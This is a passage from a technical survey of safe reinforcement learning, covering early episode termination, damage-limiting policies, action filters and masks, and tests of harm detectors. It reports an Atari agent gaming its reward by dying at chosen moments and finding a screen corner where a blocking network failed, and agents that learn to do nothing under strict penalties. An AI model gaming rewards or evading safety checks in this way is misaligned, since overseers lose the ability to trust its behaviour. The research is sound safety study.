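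Recent robot experiments still rely on human intervention, but need less of it. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), a trained operator takes over when failure is "imminent but still recoverable". The operator controlled about 15–20% of steps early in training and 0–3% near the end, not counting time spent watching. *UniIntervene* (2026) automates part of the intervention. On five tasks with a real robot arm, it required 57% fewer human interventions than an earlier method, and the robot succeeded more often.

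However, people can misjudge when to intervene. *Q-OIL* (2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot and found that they tended to step in when it stopped making progress. Their corrections were better than the robot's own action in only 51.8–69.9% of cases. A robot heading quickly towards danger may not look stalled, so people who rely on this cue could intervene too late.

### Reducing the damage

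Even when nobody can prevent the harm, the system's last actions can affect how bad it is. If the car at (6, 4) brakes at every step, it hits the wall at speed 1. If it accelerates and then holds its speed, it hits the wall at speed 5, with 25 times the energy.

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu et al., 2025) applies this to a humanoid robot. A small neural network monitors the robot's posture and movement while its ordinary controller runs. When the network predicts an unavoidable fall, a second policy takes over and controls the landing to minimise damage. That policy's reward penalises impacts to the head and hands 2,000 times as heavily as impacts to the torso and thighs.

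Meng and colleagues trained the detector on simulated falls caused by pushes, slips, delays and other faults. They labelled the first two-thirds of each fall as safe and the last fraction of a second as falling, and left out the period between. The length of the last segment determines the balance between false alarms and warning time:

| Part labelled as falling | Stable states wrongly flagged | Average warning time |
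|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 seconds | 0.04% | 0.29 seconds |
| Last 0.2 seconds | 0.06% | 0.41 seconds |
| Last 0.4 seconds | 0.16% | 0.70 seconds |

The labels show only that the robot fell under its ordinary controller, so some of the flagged states may still have had a safe action.

In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the protective policy reduced the peak contact force by 68.3% compared with letting the ordinary controller continue. The share of falls in which the robot hit its head, hands or another protected part dropped from 99% to 0.7%. On a real robot, the peak impulse was 22.1% lower than when the joints went soft, a stronger alternative than doing nothing. The policy works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, but falls on stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage.

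### The case against scoring all doomed states alike

A policy like this has to practise in the states where early ending stops the episode. Otherwise, an agent can't learn to soften a crash or recover from temporary harm, such as entering a restricted area.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep training in such states but change the goal. Their method, RESPO, learns φ(s), the probability that even the safest policy will cause a violation from state s. It then maximises the average over starting states of

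(1 − φ(s)) × V(s) − φ(s) × C(s)

where V is the expected return and C is the expected total of discounted costs. When outcomes are predictable, C must also be 0 wherever φ is 0. The agent therefore pursues reward where it can remain safe, and elsewhere it tries only to reduce the total cost. When outcomes are random, it does some of both.

Yu and colleagues' reachability method instead minimises the worst violation in states with no safe action, which can leave an agent stuck. Suppose a drone in a restricted area can hover near the edge, with a violation of 4 per step, or leave through the centre, with a violation of 5 for one step. The reachability method prefers hovering because its worst violation is smaller. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is 400 for hovering forever and 5 for leaving, so RESPO's objective favours leaving. Ganai and colleagues prove that when outcomes are predictable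 and a return to safety is possible, the best policy under their objective will return, provided γ is close enough to 1. After a crash that ends the task, the agent cannot return to safety, so the only remaining benefit is reduced damage.

Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on six simulated robot tasks against methods with average cost limits and methods that aim for no violations. Among the safety methods with few violations, RESPO generally earned the highest reward. In a task where a robot had to press the right buttons among moving obstacles, Yu and colleagues' method earned slightly more but had over three times as many violations. When Ganai and colleagues went back to using the worst violation instead of the total cost in the objective, the total cost rose sharply. This supports their choice of objective, but the tests measured whole episodes, not how well agents escaped from states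 with no safe action. RESPO also does not limit violations during training.

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, start from a problem with adaptive penalties. If some violations are unavoidable, a Lagrangian method keeps raising its penalty to prevent them, which eventually disrupts learning. Their solution is to penalise only the harm beyond what a default policy, such as full braking, would have caused:

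harm = average of max(0, G_learner − max(0, G_default))

G is the worst discounted violation from the present state on, and it is positive only if a violation occurs. The program compares the two policies under the same random events, such as the same patch of slippery road. The method aims to reduce the largest harm in each episode to zero.

For the car, let G be the speed of impact and ignore discounting. At (6, 4), the car would hit the wall at speed 1 even under full braking, so an agent that hits it at speed 5 causes a harm of 4, and one that brakes fully causes none. At (7, 4), full braking would avoid the wall. If the agent instead holds its speed there and then brakes, it crashes at speed 3, causing a harm of 3. So the agent is responsible for entering a doomed state only if the default policy would have avoided it.

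Comparing averages would be less strict. Suppose a road is equally likely to be icy or dry. The default policy has a violation of 10 on ice and none on a dry road, while the learner has none on ice and 10 on a dry road. Both average 5, but on the dry road the learner causes a violation that the default policy would have avoided.

Vaskov and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rover in a U-shaped corridor and on a truck parking with a trailer. They started 20,000 agents in random states. The default policy could not avoid a violation from 50% of the rover's starting states and 22% of the truck's. "Success" in the table means reaching the goal safely from a starting state where the default policy would have been safe.

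| Method | Rover: success, chance of harm | Truck: success, chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual harm, by severity | 96%, 5% | 93%, 11% |
| Counterfactual harm, by probability | 99%, 2% | 93%, 17% |
| Comparison of averages | 97%, 5% | 90%, 14% |
| Limit on the chance of a violation, trained only from safe starts | 96%, 5% | 91%, 16% |

The counterfactual methods had the best results, but a different version did best on each task. The chance of harm is also the quantity these methods were trained to reduce, and their success rates were only two or three percentage points higher than with the ordinary limit. The extra simulation added 5% to the training time for the rover and 25% for the truck.

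The method depends heavily on the default policy. If that policy is full braking, and braking can't prevent a collision but swerving can, the agent isn't penalized for failing to swerve. Some trained agents avoided violations that the default policies in these experiments did not, so those policies were not the safest possible. Comparing the agent with the default policy also requires replaying the same random events, which is easy in a simulator but not on a real road.

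A single terminal penalty is simpler because the designer needs no default policy or measure of damage. Xie and colleagues assign one fixed value to every irreversible state, so their program can also skip the usual value updates for those states.

Ending the record with a penalty is also harder to exploit, because nothing the agent does afterwards can improve its score. If penalties depend on the damage, an agent may accept a minor crash in exchange for a larger reward. Similarly, the agent in the Road Runner experiments could die at the right moment to repeat the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. The blocking network prevented this at first, but after 16 million frames the agent found a corner of the screen where the network failed to detect the danger. If the record had ended at each death with a sufficient penalty, the agent would have gained no extra points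 by dying.

RESPO and the counterfactual method reduce this incentive, since both still penalise avoidable harm. But both depend on estimates that can be wrong. If RESPO overestimates φ, the agent gives up reward in states where it could have stayed safe. If the counterfactual method overestimates the damage from the default policy, it fails to penalise harm that the agent caused.

Training two policies avoids much of this conflict. The task policy's record ends with a fixed penalty when that policy reaches a state with no safe action. A second policy starts its episodes in those states and learns to limit the damage, as the protective policy in SafeFall does. The system can then reduce harm without rewarding the task policy for it.

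### Software agents and irreversible actions

A language-model agent that sends emails or makes payments has the same problem as the car, because stopping the agent does not cancel a payment request that a bank has already accepted. After an early ending, the training program can restore everything in a sandbox, which is an isolated copy of the software, but it can't do this with real accounts.

*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what an agent should do when a tool fails to confirm a result. If a request to create an invoice times out, the service may have rejected it, may have completed it or may still be processing it. Sending the request again could create a second invoice, while stopping could leave the customer without one.

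Their system uses the strict definition of a safe action, allowing an action only if it would add no violation in any situation that fits the evidence so far. That definition would keep the car with slipping brakes parked. It leaves software agents more options than it leaves the car, because they can usually wait, check a record or hand the task to a person. But waiting does not stop a duplicate payment already on its way. If only the bank can cancel it, the agent cannot prevent the harm but the bank still can, much as the emergency brake could still save the car.

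Undoing an action has limits too. An agent can delete a record, but it can't retract a message someone has already received. An attempt to undo an action can also time out, leaving the agent with a second uncertain result. Zhu and colleagues therefore count a task as complete only if the evidence shows that the goal has been met and that no pending request can spoil it. They don't count handing the task to a person as completion.

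Two language models each attempted 29 simulated cases. They completed 30 of the 58 attempts when a planning program recommended the next action, and 9 when they had only the evidence and instructions. The same safety check applied in both conditions, so the difference reflects task completion rather than safety. The planner had a complete list of the ways each service could behave, which a real service may not provide. In a separate test without language models, simple rules and the planner each completed 28 of 37 cases.

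*Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with the period after harm has occurred. It defines harm recovery as moving from a harmful state to a safe one in the way people would prefer. In one example, an agent posts a file of sensitive employee data in a public channel. The agent then deletes the message, checks who has access to the file, shares it in the correct channel and tells the people affected.

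Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of recovery plans to learn which plans people prefer. People generally favoured quick, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones, but they often disagreed. Li and colleagues then trained a small model on these judgements to choose among ten plans written by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested the small model on BackBench, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent must repair damage on a real computer system. Based on their choices, human judges would prefer its recoveries to the unaided agent's about 67% of the time.

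This result shows that the recoveries were better, but it doesn't measure how often they fully repaired the damage. The method assumes that something else has already detected the harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some damage is irreversible and warn that the ability to recover could weaken the incentive to prevent harm. If a designer used recovery scores as a training reward, an agent might similarly learn to accept harm that it could easily repair. Giving a fixed penalty for the original harm and scoring recovery separately would reduce that risk.

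## How early endings affect what the agent learns

When a training program ends an episode early, the agent never experiences what would have come next. This saves time if the agent would have learned nothing from the rest of the episode. But it can also keep the agent from learning about places it needs to reach, or make it so cautious that it does nothing.

### Ending at the violation

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies the simplest case, in which the episode ends when the agent violates the constraint. It takes a CMDP with a cost limit C and adds an end state. While the running total of costs is at most C, the environment works as usual. Once the total exceeds C, the agent moves to the end state and receives a fixed reward, r_e. If outcomes are predictable and r_e is low enough, the best policy in this early-terminated process is also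 the best policy that meets the limit in the original problem, so an ordinary learning algorithm can solve the constrained problem.

To show that this saves experience, Sun and colleagues use regret, the total reward an agent loses during training compared with the best policy. For a task with predictable outcomes, |S| states, |A| actions and episodes of H steps, the best possible guarantee on regret is 2H|S||A|. Suppose that only a set S_c of forbidden states carries a cost, and that an agent can't leave this set after entering it. Ending the episode on entry replaces all the forbidden states with a single end state. The worst-case regret without early ending is then larger by a factor of at least

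|S| / (|S| − |S_c| + 1)

If 900 of 1,000 states are forbidden, the factor is 1,000/101, or about 10. If only 100 are forbidden, it is about 1.1. Episodes also become shorter, which saves additional steps that the formula leaves out.

The factor compares worst cases from two different tasks, so it does not predict how much early ending reduces regret on any particular task. The regret without early ending comes from a task whose constraint is so loose that every policy meets it, while the regret with early ending comes from a task with forbidden states.

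Ending episodes early also has a drawback, which Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. They let an agent move at random in a space containing lines of lava. The agent covered much more of the space when the lava had no effect than when touching it ended the episode. A neural network trained on the episodes that lava could end has to extrapolate to choose actions in the parts of the space the agent didn't reach.

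Sun and colleagues address this by giving the agent a summary of its last few states, actions and rewards. Two small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, produce the summary, one for the policy and one for the value estimate. Researchers had used such "context models" to help an agent carry skills from one task to another, and Sun and colleagues treat different starting states as different tasks. The rest of the algorithm is TD3, a standard method for continuous actions.

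In mazes with lava, the agent started in the centre and had 32 steps to reach a goal at the edge. The table gives the number of successful runs out of ten:

| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2 | 2 |
| CPO | 4 | 0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 1 |
| Early ending with context networks | 10 | 8 |

Part of the improvement comes from the context networks, which also outperformed plain TD3 in 13 of the 16 standard control tasks that Sun and colleagues used to test general learning speed. Clearer evidence that early endings help comes from three simulated robots that had to move forward without falling. Both TD3 and the context version learned to walk or hop when episodes ended at a fall, but neither learned any of the three tasks without those endings.

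Sun and colleagues also tried early ending on tasks that allow some cost, such as a car that may touch hazards up to a limit of 50 per episode. They set the limit to zero during training and ended the episode at the first contact. In the car task, this gave more reward and less cost than letting the agent track its remaining budget and time. But the method fails if the agent must incur some cost to succeed. In their counterexample, the agent starts inside a ring of costly ground and may cross it once. If training episodes end at the ring, the agent never experiences what lies outside.

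### Moving the ending earlier

The regret argument requires only that the agent can't leave the forbidden set. If harm is permanent, the harm states and the states with no safe action together form such a set, so the formula also applies to endings before harm. The braking car, with speeds from 0 to 5 and distances from 1 to 20, has 120 states plus a collision state. Ending episodes only at the collision gives a factor of 121/121, so it saves nothing. Twenty of the 120 states have no safe action, and ending episodes there as well gives 121/101, or about 1.2.

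Ending an episode once harm is unavoidable also saves steps and gives the agent its penalty sooner. Both benefits grow with the time left before the harm occurs. If a failed episode normally lasts 150 steps and harm becomes unavoidable after step 50, ending it there saves two-thirds of the steps and moves the penalty 100 steps earlier. The drawback is that the agent sees even fewer states, which matters mainly if the detector raises false alarms.

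Sun and colleagues ended episodes at the violation, so their results do not measure these benefits. SAILR ends the learner's record before harm but also brings in a backup policy, so its results reflect both changes. None of the experiments described below isolates the effect of ending episodes earlier. To isolate it, researchers would have to train the same agent with each kind of ending, at the violation and before it, adjust the penalty for the delay between the two, and compare how many steps each version needs to reach the same safety and return.

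### Ending with a probability

An ending at every violation works badly when violations are frequent and minor. A walking robot may have limits on the torque, speed and acceleration of every joint, and an untrained robot breaks some of them almost constantly. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, replace the all-or-nothing ending with a partial one. Their method, Constraints as Terminations, maximises the average of

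Σₜ [γ(1 − δ₀) × γ(1 − δ₁) × … × γ(1 − δₜ)] rₜ

Here δₜ is the probability that the agent's future reward ends at step t. The program does not reset the robot. It just reduces the reward from that step onwards, as if the episode had ended with probability δₜ. The probability depends on the worst violation at that step:

δ = largest value, over all constraints, of p × min(1, violation / recent largest violation)

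Each constraint has its own p, the highest probability it can produce. The "recent largest violation" is a moving average of the largest violation in each batch of experience.

Suppose a joint has a torque limit of 3 newton-metres, the recent largest violation is 2, and p is 0.25. A torque of 4 exceeds the limit by 1, so δ is 0.125 and the robot keeps 87.5% of its future reward. If it stays at that torque for ten steps, it keeps only 26%. If it exceeds the limit by only 0.5 over those ten steps, it keeps 52%, so even a partial correction increases its reward. An ordinary ending would penalise both cases equally. Because the formula divides by the recent maximum, the incentive to improve does not fade as violations become smaller.

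Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for collisions of the knees or body and for excessive foot forces. For the other constraints, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so that the robot could explore first and follow the constraints more strictly later. All rewards have to be zero or positive, as in the lunar robot's training, which also used partial endings.

They compared four methods on a simulated four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms:

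| Method | Total reward | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| End at any violation | 0 | not applicable |
| p = 1 for every constraint | 0 | not applicable |
| N-P3O, a constrained method | 593 | 8% |
| Constraints as Terminations | 683 | 0.5% |

Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that ending the episode at every violation failed because the robot broke some constraint from the start, which cut off all feedback. They tested a rule similar to that of Sun and colleagues, but by modifying their own algorithm, so the test provides little evidence about the context networks. It is also weak evidence against ending episodes when no safe action is left, because a robot that briefly uses too much torque can usually still correct itself, and an exact detector would let that episode continue.

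They then trained policies in simulation for rough ground and ran them on a real robot, Solo-12, using motion capture to locate it on a map of the course. One version rewarded the robot for moving at the commanded speed, while another made the speed a constraint. A third applied the rules on walking style, such as keeping the body level, on obstacles as well as on flat ground. Each cell shows the success rate over 40 attempts, followed by the share of time over the torque limit.

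| Obstacle | Speed as a reward | Speed as a constraint | Style rules always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100%, 0.08% | 97.5%, 0.5% | 50%, 2.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5%, 0.3% | 85%, 1.8% | 40%, 4.8% |
| Slope | 97.5%, 0.3% | 95%, 1.2% | 30%, 2.0% |
| High platform | 77.5%, 1.1% | 85%, 3.4% | 17.5%, 5.4% |

When speed was a reward, the robot often wouldn't climb the stairs sideways. When speed was a constraint, standing still violated it, so the robot tried harder and broke the torque limit more often. The last column shows the effect of a constraint that is wrong for the situation, because a robot can't climb onto a platform while keeping its body level.

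A detector that gives a probability instead of a yes or no could supply δ. If there is a 20% chance that the last action made harm unavoidable, 80% of the future reward is a fair estimate of what the agent can expect. Each δ should include only the risk added at that step, because a warning that stayed at 20% for ten steps would otherwise cut the future reward to 11%.

### When strict rules teach inaction

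*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents a benchmark of six tasks built on the video game Doom, in which the agent sees only first-person images. Each task has a soft version, which allows total cost up to a set limit, and a hard version, in which a violation either ends the episode as a failure or destroys most of the agent's progress. For example, lava normally takes one point of health from the agent per step, but in the hard version it kills the agent at once.

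With soft limits, the algorithms learned useful behaviour. The best of them, PPO-PID, adjusts its penalty with a feedback controller. At the easiest level, its agent climbed down a cave for a reward of 232 and a cost of 44. The agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, jumped instead, for a reward of 243 and a cost of 476.

The hard limits changed the results completely. The table shows average rewards at the easiest level over five runs.

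| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, soft limit | PPO-Lagrangian, hard limit | PPO, hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry weapons without overloading | 7.5 | 0.01 | 14.0 |
| Collect items among lava | 42.4 | 1.2 | 15.5 |
| Collect medicine, avoid poison | 36.4 | 0.01 | 18.1 |
| Hit targets, spare bystanders | 29.1 | 0.15 | 10.1 |
| Climb down a cave | 147 | 194 | 38.4 |
| Blow up barrels, spare bystanders | 21.5 | 0.03 | 3.7 |

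In five of the six tasks, the PPO-Lagrangian agent earned almost no reward. It had learned that not attempting the task was the surest way to avoid violations. The form of the penalty probably contributed. When the cost limit is zero, the average cost can never go below it, so the Lagrangian multiplier can rise but never fall. The hard versions also impose larger costs, so early ending alone does not explain the results.

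The cave was the exception. The agent is rewarded there for every bit of depth, so small safe steps earn reward from the beginning. PPO jumped, took damage and had its episode cut short, so it earned a fifth of the safe agent's reward. In the weapons task, PPO even learned to leave heavy weapons behind without receiving any cost signal, because overloading made it lose everything it was carrying. An agent can therefore learn safe behaviour from a harsh ending if it can discover a safe way to earn reward.

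Penalties led to inaction in the soft versions too. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents on the reward minus a multiple of the cost. In the medicine task, raising the multiple from 0.1 to 2 reduced the cost from 50 to 0.03 and the reward from 95 to 0. They suggest starting with a generous cost limit and gradually tightening it to zero, although they did not test this. Constraints as Terminations takes a similar approach by raising p during training.

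### Ending the episode or blocking the action

Instead of letting an unsafe action end the episode, a program can block it. Suppose the braking car is at (7, 4), where braking is the only safe action, and the agent tries to hold its speed. What it learns depends on the training method:

| Training method | What happens | What the agent learns about holding |
|---|---|---|
| No safety method | The car moves to (3, 4) and crashes one step later | It leads to a crash, after a delay |
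| Early ending | The car moves to (3, 4) and the episode ends with a penalty | It is bad |
| Mask | The agent can't choose to hold | Nothing |
| Replacement | The car brakes instead | It is as good as braking |
| Replacement with a penalty | The car brakes and the agent loses some reward | It is worse than braking |

Blocking keeps the car safe and lets the episode continue, so the agent can practise in states beyond (7, 4). Early ending gives the agent a clear reason to brake. Which method to use depends partly on whether the block will still be there after training.

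### What the agent misses when a filter corrects it

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyse filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose steering is safe up to 0.2. Whether the agent proposes 0.3 or 0.9, the filter carries out 0.2, so the agent receives the same reward and reaches the same next state. Markgraf and colleagues call this "action aliasing". An accurate value estimate is the same for all these unsafe actions, so it gives the agent no reason to move from 0.9 towards the safe range.

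There are two ways to build a filter that corrects the agent's proposed actions into training. In the first, the filter is part of the environment, and the agent learns its effects from experience. In the second, it is part of the policy, and the learning algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposed action would alter the corrected one. The best achievable value is the same either way. For some algorithms with random policies, every update is also the same.

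With deterministic policies, aliasing is more harmful when the filter is part of the policy than when it is part of the environment. Changing the proposed action from 0.9 to 0.89 doesn't alter the corrected action, so the calculated effect is zero. If the filter is part of the environment, the learner relies on an estimated value, and errors in that estimate may by chance push the action in a useful direction. In tests with TD3, putting the filter in the environment worked clearly better on three of four tasks, including balancing a quadrotor and managing a building's energy use.

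The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. With a weight of 1, proposing 0.3 incurs a penalty of 0.01 and proposing 0.9 incurs 0.49, so the agent again has a reason to propose actions closer to the safe range. Markgraf and colleagues also trained a separate value estimate for future penalties and used it when the filter was part of the policy. With this or a simpler penalty on each correction, treating the filter as part of the policy matched or beat treating it as part of the environment on all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. Penalties slightly reduced one algorithm's performance in a navigation task where the best route ran close to obstacles.

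### What the agent can learn behind a perfect filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) proves that a filter need not reduce the final return. The proof assumes that every episode starts inside the viability kernel and that the filter is perfect, meaning it replaces an action only if the action could take the agent out of the kernel. Under these conditions, an agent that learns the best policy for the filtered environment performs as well as the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays in place after training.

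This is consistent with the aliasing problem. The agent may keep proposing to hold at (7, 4) forever, but the filter always turns this into braking, so the car behaves perfectly. The theorem concerns only where learning ends up, so aliasing can still slow learning down.

Their experiments include a direct comparison between blocking actions and ending episodes. A simulated car had to either reach a goal among pillars or circle quickly inside a walled square. One agent trained with a filter that simulated a backup policy before accepting each action. Another trained with soft actor-critic and no filter, and its episodes ended at each violation.

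Over five runs of each task, the filtered agent had no violations, while the unfiltered agent had many, though it became safer as it learned. Both agents reached a similar return in the goal task. The filtered agent got a higher return in the circling task, where high speed near the walls often ended the unfiltered agent's episodes.

These results favour blocking when a reliable filter exists. They don't test early ending at its best, since the episodes ended only at the violation and without an added penalty. The violation counts also cover only the training of the task policy, not the earlier training of the filter's backup policy, which Oh and colleagues did in a simulator.

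### What happens when the shield is removed

A designer may have a shield in the simulator but not on the real system. The true list of safe actions may come from information that only the simulator has, such as the exact position of every object. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, measured what happens when such help disappears. Their masks removed every action that was unsafe or could not work, such as descending stairs where there are none. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, their largest network gave these returns:

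| Training | Return with the true mask | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | not used | 43.9 |
| Mask | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask, plus learning to predict it | 48.8 | 43.2, using its own predictions |

The masked agent collapsed because it had never needed to recognise which actions were valid. As evidence, the network's internal representations of states where an action was valid correlated at about 0.8 or higher with those of states where it was invalid.

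Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained the same network to predict the mask. They gave more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour and little to mistakes about actions it would never choose. The correlation fell to about 0.4, and the agent could use its own predictions when the true mask was unavailable. The method needs correct labels during training, and they tested it only with discrete actions and symbolic descriptions of the state. Such a predictor could also serve as a detector by flagging states where it predicts that no action is safe.

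Training without a mask has its own problem. Imagine a long corridor with a staircase at the end. The "descend" action is useless everywhere in the corridor, so each update makes it less likely. The same network parameters control the action at the staircase, where the agent hasn't been yet, so it becomes less likely there too. Zabounidis and colleagues prove, for a simplified network, that the probability of the action a at the unvisited state s* obeys

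probability of a at s* ≤ e^(−K) / n

where n is the number of actions and K adds up the effect of all the updates so far. K grows faster when the network describes the corridor and the staircase in similar ways. In Craftax, the probability of descending at a staircase began at 1/43, or about 2.3%, and fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames. It stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it remained between about 50% and 100%.

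Ending episodes early could cause the same problem. Suppose that swerving hard ends the episode nearly everywhere, but is the only way to avoid a crash at one rare junction. By the time the agent first reaches the junction, penalties from ordinary roads could have made it unlikely to swerve there. Starting some episodes near the junction would let the agent practise swerving where it works.

An agent that must eventually act without a shield needs some experience of what is unsafe. SAILR provides this by ending the learner's record each time the shield overrides an action. Markgraf and colleagues study penalties that provide it without ending the record. The designer has to remove the shield in a simulator to check whether either approach has worked.

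### Rewarding randomness

*Viability of Future Actions* shows that the bonus soft actor-critic gives for acting unpredictably also steers the agent away from states with few safe actions. The bonus is proportional to entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. An agent that must stay safe can spread its choices only over safe actions, so

entropy in a state ≤ ln(number of safe actions)

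For the braking car at speed 4, this gives:

| Distance | Safe actions | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | brake, hold, accelerate | 1.10 |
| 11 | brake, hold | 0.69 |
| 7 | brake | 0 |

The agent maximises its return plus the discounted sum of future entropy, weighted by a temperature α. The entropy term favours distances from the wall where the agent has more actions to choose from, even if driving closer would earn slightly more reward. In a grid world with a cliff, raising the temperature moved the agent's most likely path further from the edge. The agent took longer to reach its target but was less likely to fall when random disturbances changed its actions. This protection could be valuable in a real system, where a single disturbance can leave the agent with no safe action.

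The effect depends on having a rule or a large enough penalty to discourage unsafe actions. Without one, the agent earns the same bonus for spreading its choices over actions that lead to harm. The effect also depends on how the designer divides up the actions. If the car had ten almost identical braking settings, (7, 4) could appear to offer plenty of choice even though only one manoeuvre was safe.

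Ending an episode strengthens the effect, because the agent loses its future bonuses as well as its future rewards. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and three safe actions at every step, those bonuses are worth up to 11 units of return, which is a substantial extra penalty if ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. The designer can't rely on this penalty, because it disappears if the temperature falls to zero during training.

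### Disallowed actions in language-model training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, trained language models to choose chess moves from a list of allowed moves in the prompt. If a model's answer is unreadable or names a move that isn't on the list, the program ends the attempt and gives a fixed penalty. The model can still write a disallowed move, so this is closer to early ending than to an ordinary mask.

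Each attempt consists of a single move, so ending it costs the model no future reward. The penalty does all the work. It can also be uninformative, because the training method compares several answers to the same prompt:

score of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If all four answers name the same mediocre move, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing. Suppose instead that three answers name that move, for a reward of 0.5, and the fourth names an illegal move, for a penalty of −1. The mediocre move then scores +0.58 and the illegal one −1.73. The model becomes more likely to play the mediocre move only because the alternative was illegal.

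In the chess study, an engine rates every move in advance. If none of the model's answers in a group contains the best allowed move, the program removes the moves the model has already tried from the allowed list and asks again. It repeats this until the model names the best move or runs out of rounds. The model has to consider moves it would normally ignore, and each round provides a new comparison for training.

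This method learned faster than strong alternatives and gave better final results on unseen chess puzzles and in full games against an engine. The improvement comes from the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the penalty for disallowed moves contributed.

In chess, the model also can't avoid penalties by doing nothing, because it has to name a move. An agent that sends emails or makes payments can often choose to do nothing. If its training penalised every forbidden action but gave little reward for finishing the task, it could learn to leave the task undone, much as the agents in HASARD learned not to pick up the medicine.

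## Testing the detector and the trained agent

An agent that causes no harm late in training may have learned to act safely, to stand still, or to depend on a detector that the designer plans to remove. A count of harms does not distinguish these cases, so the designer has to test the detector and the agent separately as well as together.

### A test that others can repeat

The procedure needs a simulator that can save a state and restart from it:

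1. Write down the harm states, the tolerance for risk, the look-ahead and the terminal penalty. Then freeze the detector.
2. Train at least five agents with early ending and five whose episodes end only at the harm, for the same number of steps. Count every harm, including those that supplied the detector's training data.
3. Freeze the agents and run each one twice from the same new starting states. In one set of runs, let the detector trigger its usual response, such as a backup controller. In the other, switch it off.
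4. Collect test states that played no part in training the detector, some from random positions and some from the trained agents' runs. Take one state from each run, because neighbouring states are not independent.
5. Restart from each test state to find out whether harm is avoidable, and label the state "avoidable", "unavoidable" or "unresolved".
6. Compare the labels with the detector's flags, and report the unresolved states separately.

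| Measurement | Calculation |
|---|---|
| False alarm rate | Share of avoidable test states that the detector flags |
| Miss rate | Share of unavoidable test states that it does not flag |
| Warning time | Steps from the first flag to the harm, in runs that continue after the flag |
| Harms during training | Number per million steps |
| Harms after training | Share of episodes that end in harm, with the detector on and off |

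A warning can come too early. With speeds up to 5, the braking car crashes at most four steps after a crash becomes unavoidable. A detector that warns ten steps before a crash has therefore raised a false alarm, because the crash was still avoidable.

A low false alarm rate can also be misleading. Suppose a trained agent is in a state with no safe action on one step in 1,000, and the detector flags all of those states and 1% of the others. Then about ten of every eleven flags are false alarms.

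A good agent rarely fails, so its runs may contain few states with no safe action. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, find more of these states by fuzzing, which here means steering random outcomes towards harm. In most of their test problems with random outcomes, this produced many more failures than ordinary random runs. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) also found more faults by fuzzing than by random testing in all but one task. States found by fuzzing help to reveal which ones the detector misses, but they are too unusual to show how often it misses them.

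### Auditing a flagged state

If outcomes are predictable, a single run that avoids harm proves that a flag was a false alarm, because the agent could repeat the same actions. The run must either last longer than harm can take to occur or return to a state it has already visited, since the agent could then repeat the loop forever.

Failed runs prove much less. From (7, 4), a driver who picks one of the three actions at random at each step has a 1 in 81 chance of braking all four times needed to stop, so there is a 29% chance that 100 attempts all fail. The tester might then conclude that the crash was unavoidable, although braking would have prevented it.

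Jain and colleagues count a failure against a policy only if another policy could have avoided it. One of their checks is limited to policies that differ from the trained one in at most one decision per run. Finding a safe policy this way shows that the failure was avoidable. The failure may still have been avoidable if the check finds none, because a considerable share of avoidable failures required changing more than one decision.

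Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, instead give the same task to an independent planner. If the planner completes it safely, the agent was at fault. If the planner finds no safe plan, they attribute the failure to the environment. The second conclusion is less certain, because the planner searches only to a limited depth. Its plan must also reach a goal, and a state can have safe actions without a safe route to the goal.

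When outcomes are random, one surviving run shows only that harm was not certain, so the tester has to choose a policy and run it many times from the flagged state. If the policy survives 40 of 100 runs, the lowest achievable risk is very probably below 70%, so a flag that means "at least 90% risk" was wrong.

### Deciding by exact search

In small problems with a known model, a program can determine whether a state is safe. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) compares three ways to do this. It defines a state as safe if some policy starting there is certain to avoid harm.

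Prop-U is a version of the backward recursion, so it begins by listing every harm state. The test problems had too many harm states to fit in 12 gigabytes of memory.

TarjanSafe, which Jain and colleagues developed, searches forwards from the state being checked and stops when it finds a safe policy, often a simple loop. It can examine the same states many times. Schmalz and Jain construct a family of problems in which TarjanSafe must follow about a billion paths in a case with only 62 states.

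Their new algorithm, iPI, also searches forwards, but it repairs one policy step by step. If the policy can reach a known unsafe state, iPI looks for a different action. It marks a state as unsafe when every action there can lead to an unsafe state. Each unsuccessful round marks at least one more state, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of states.

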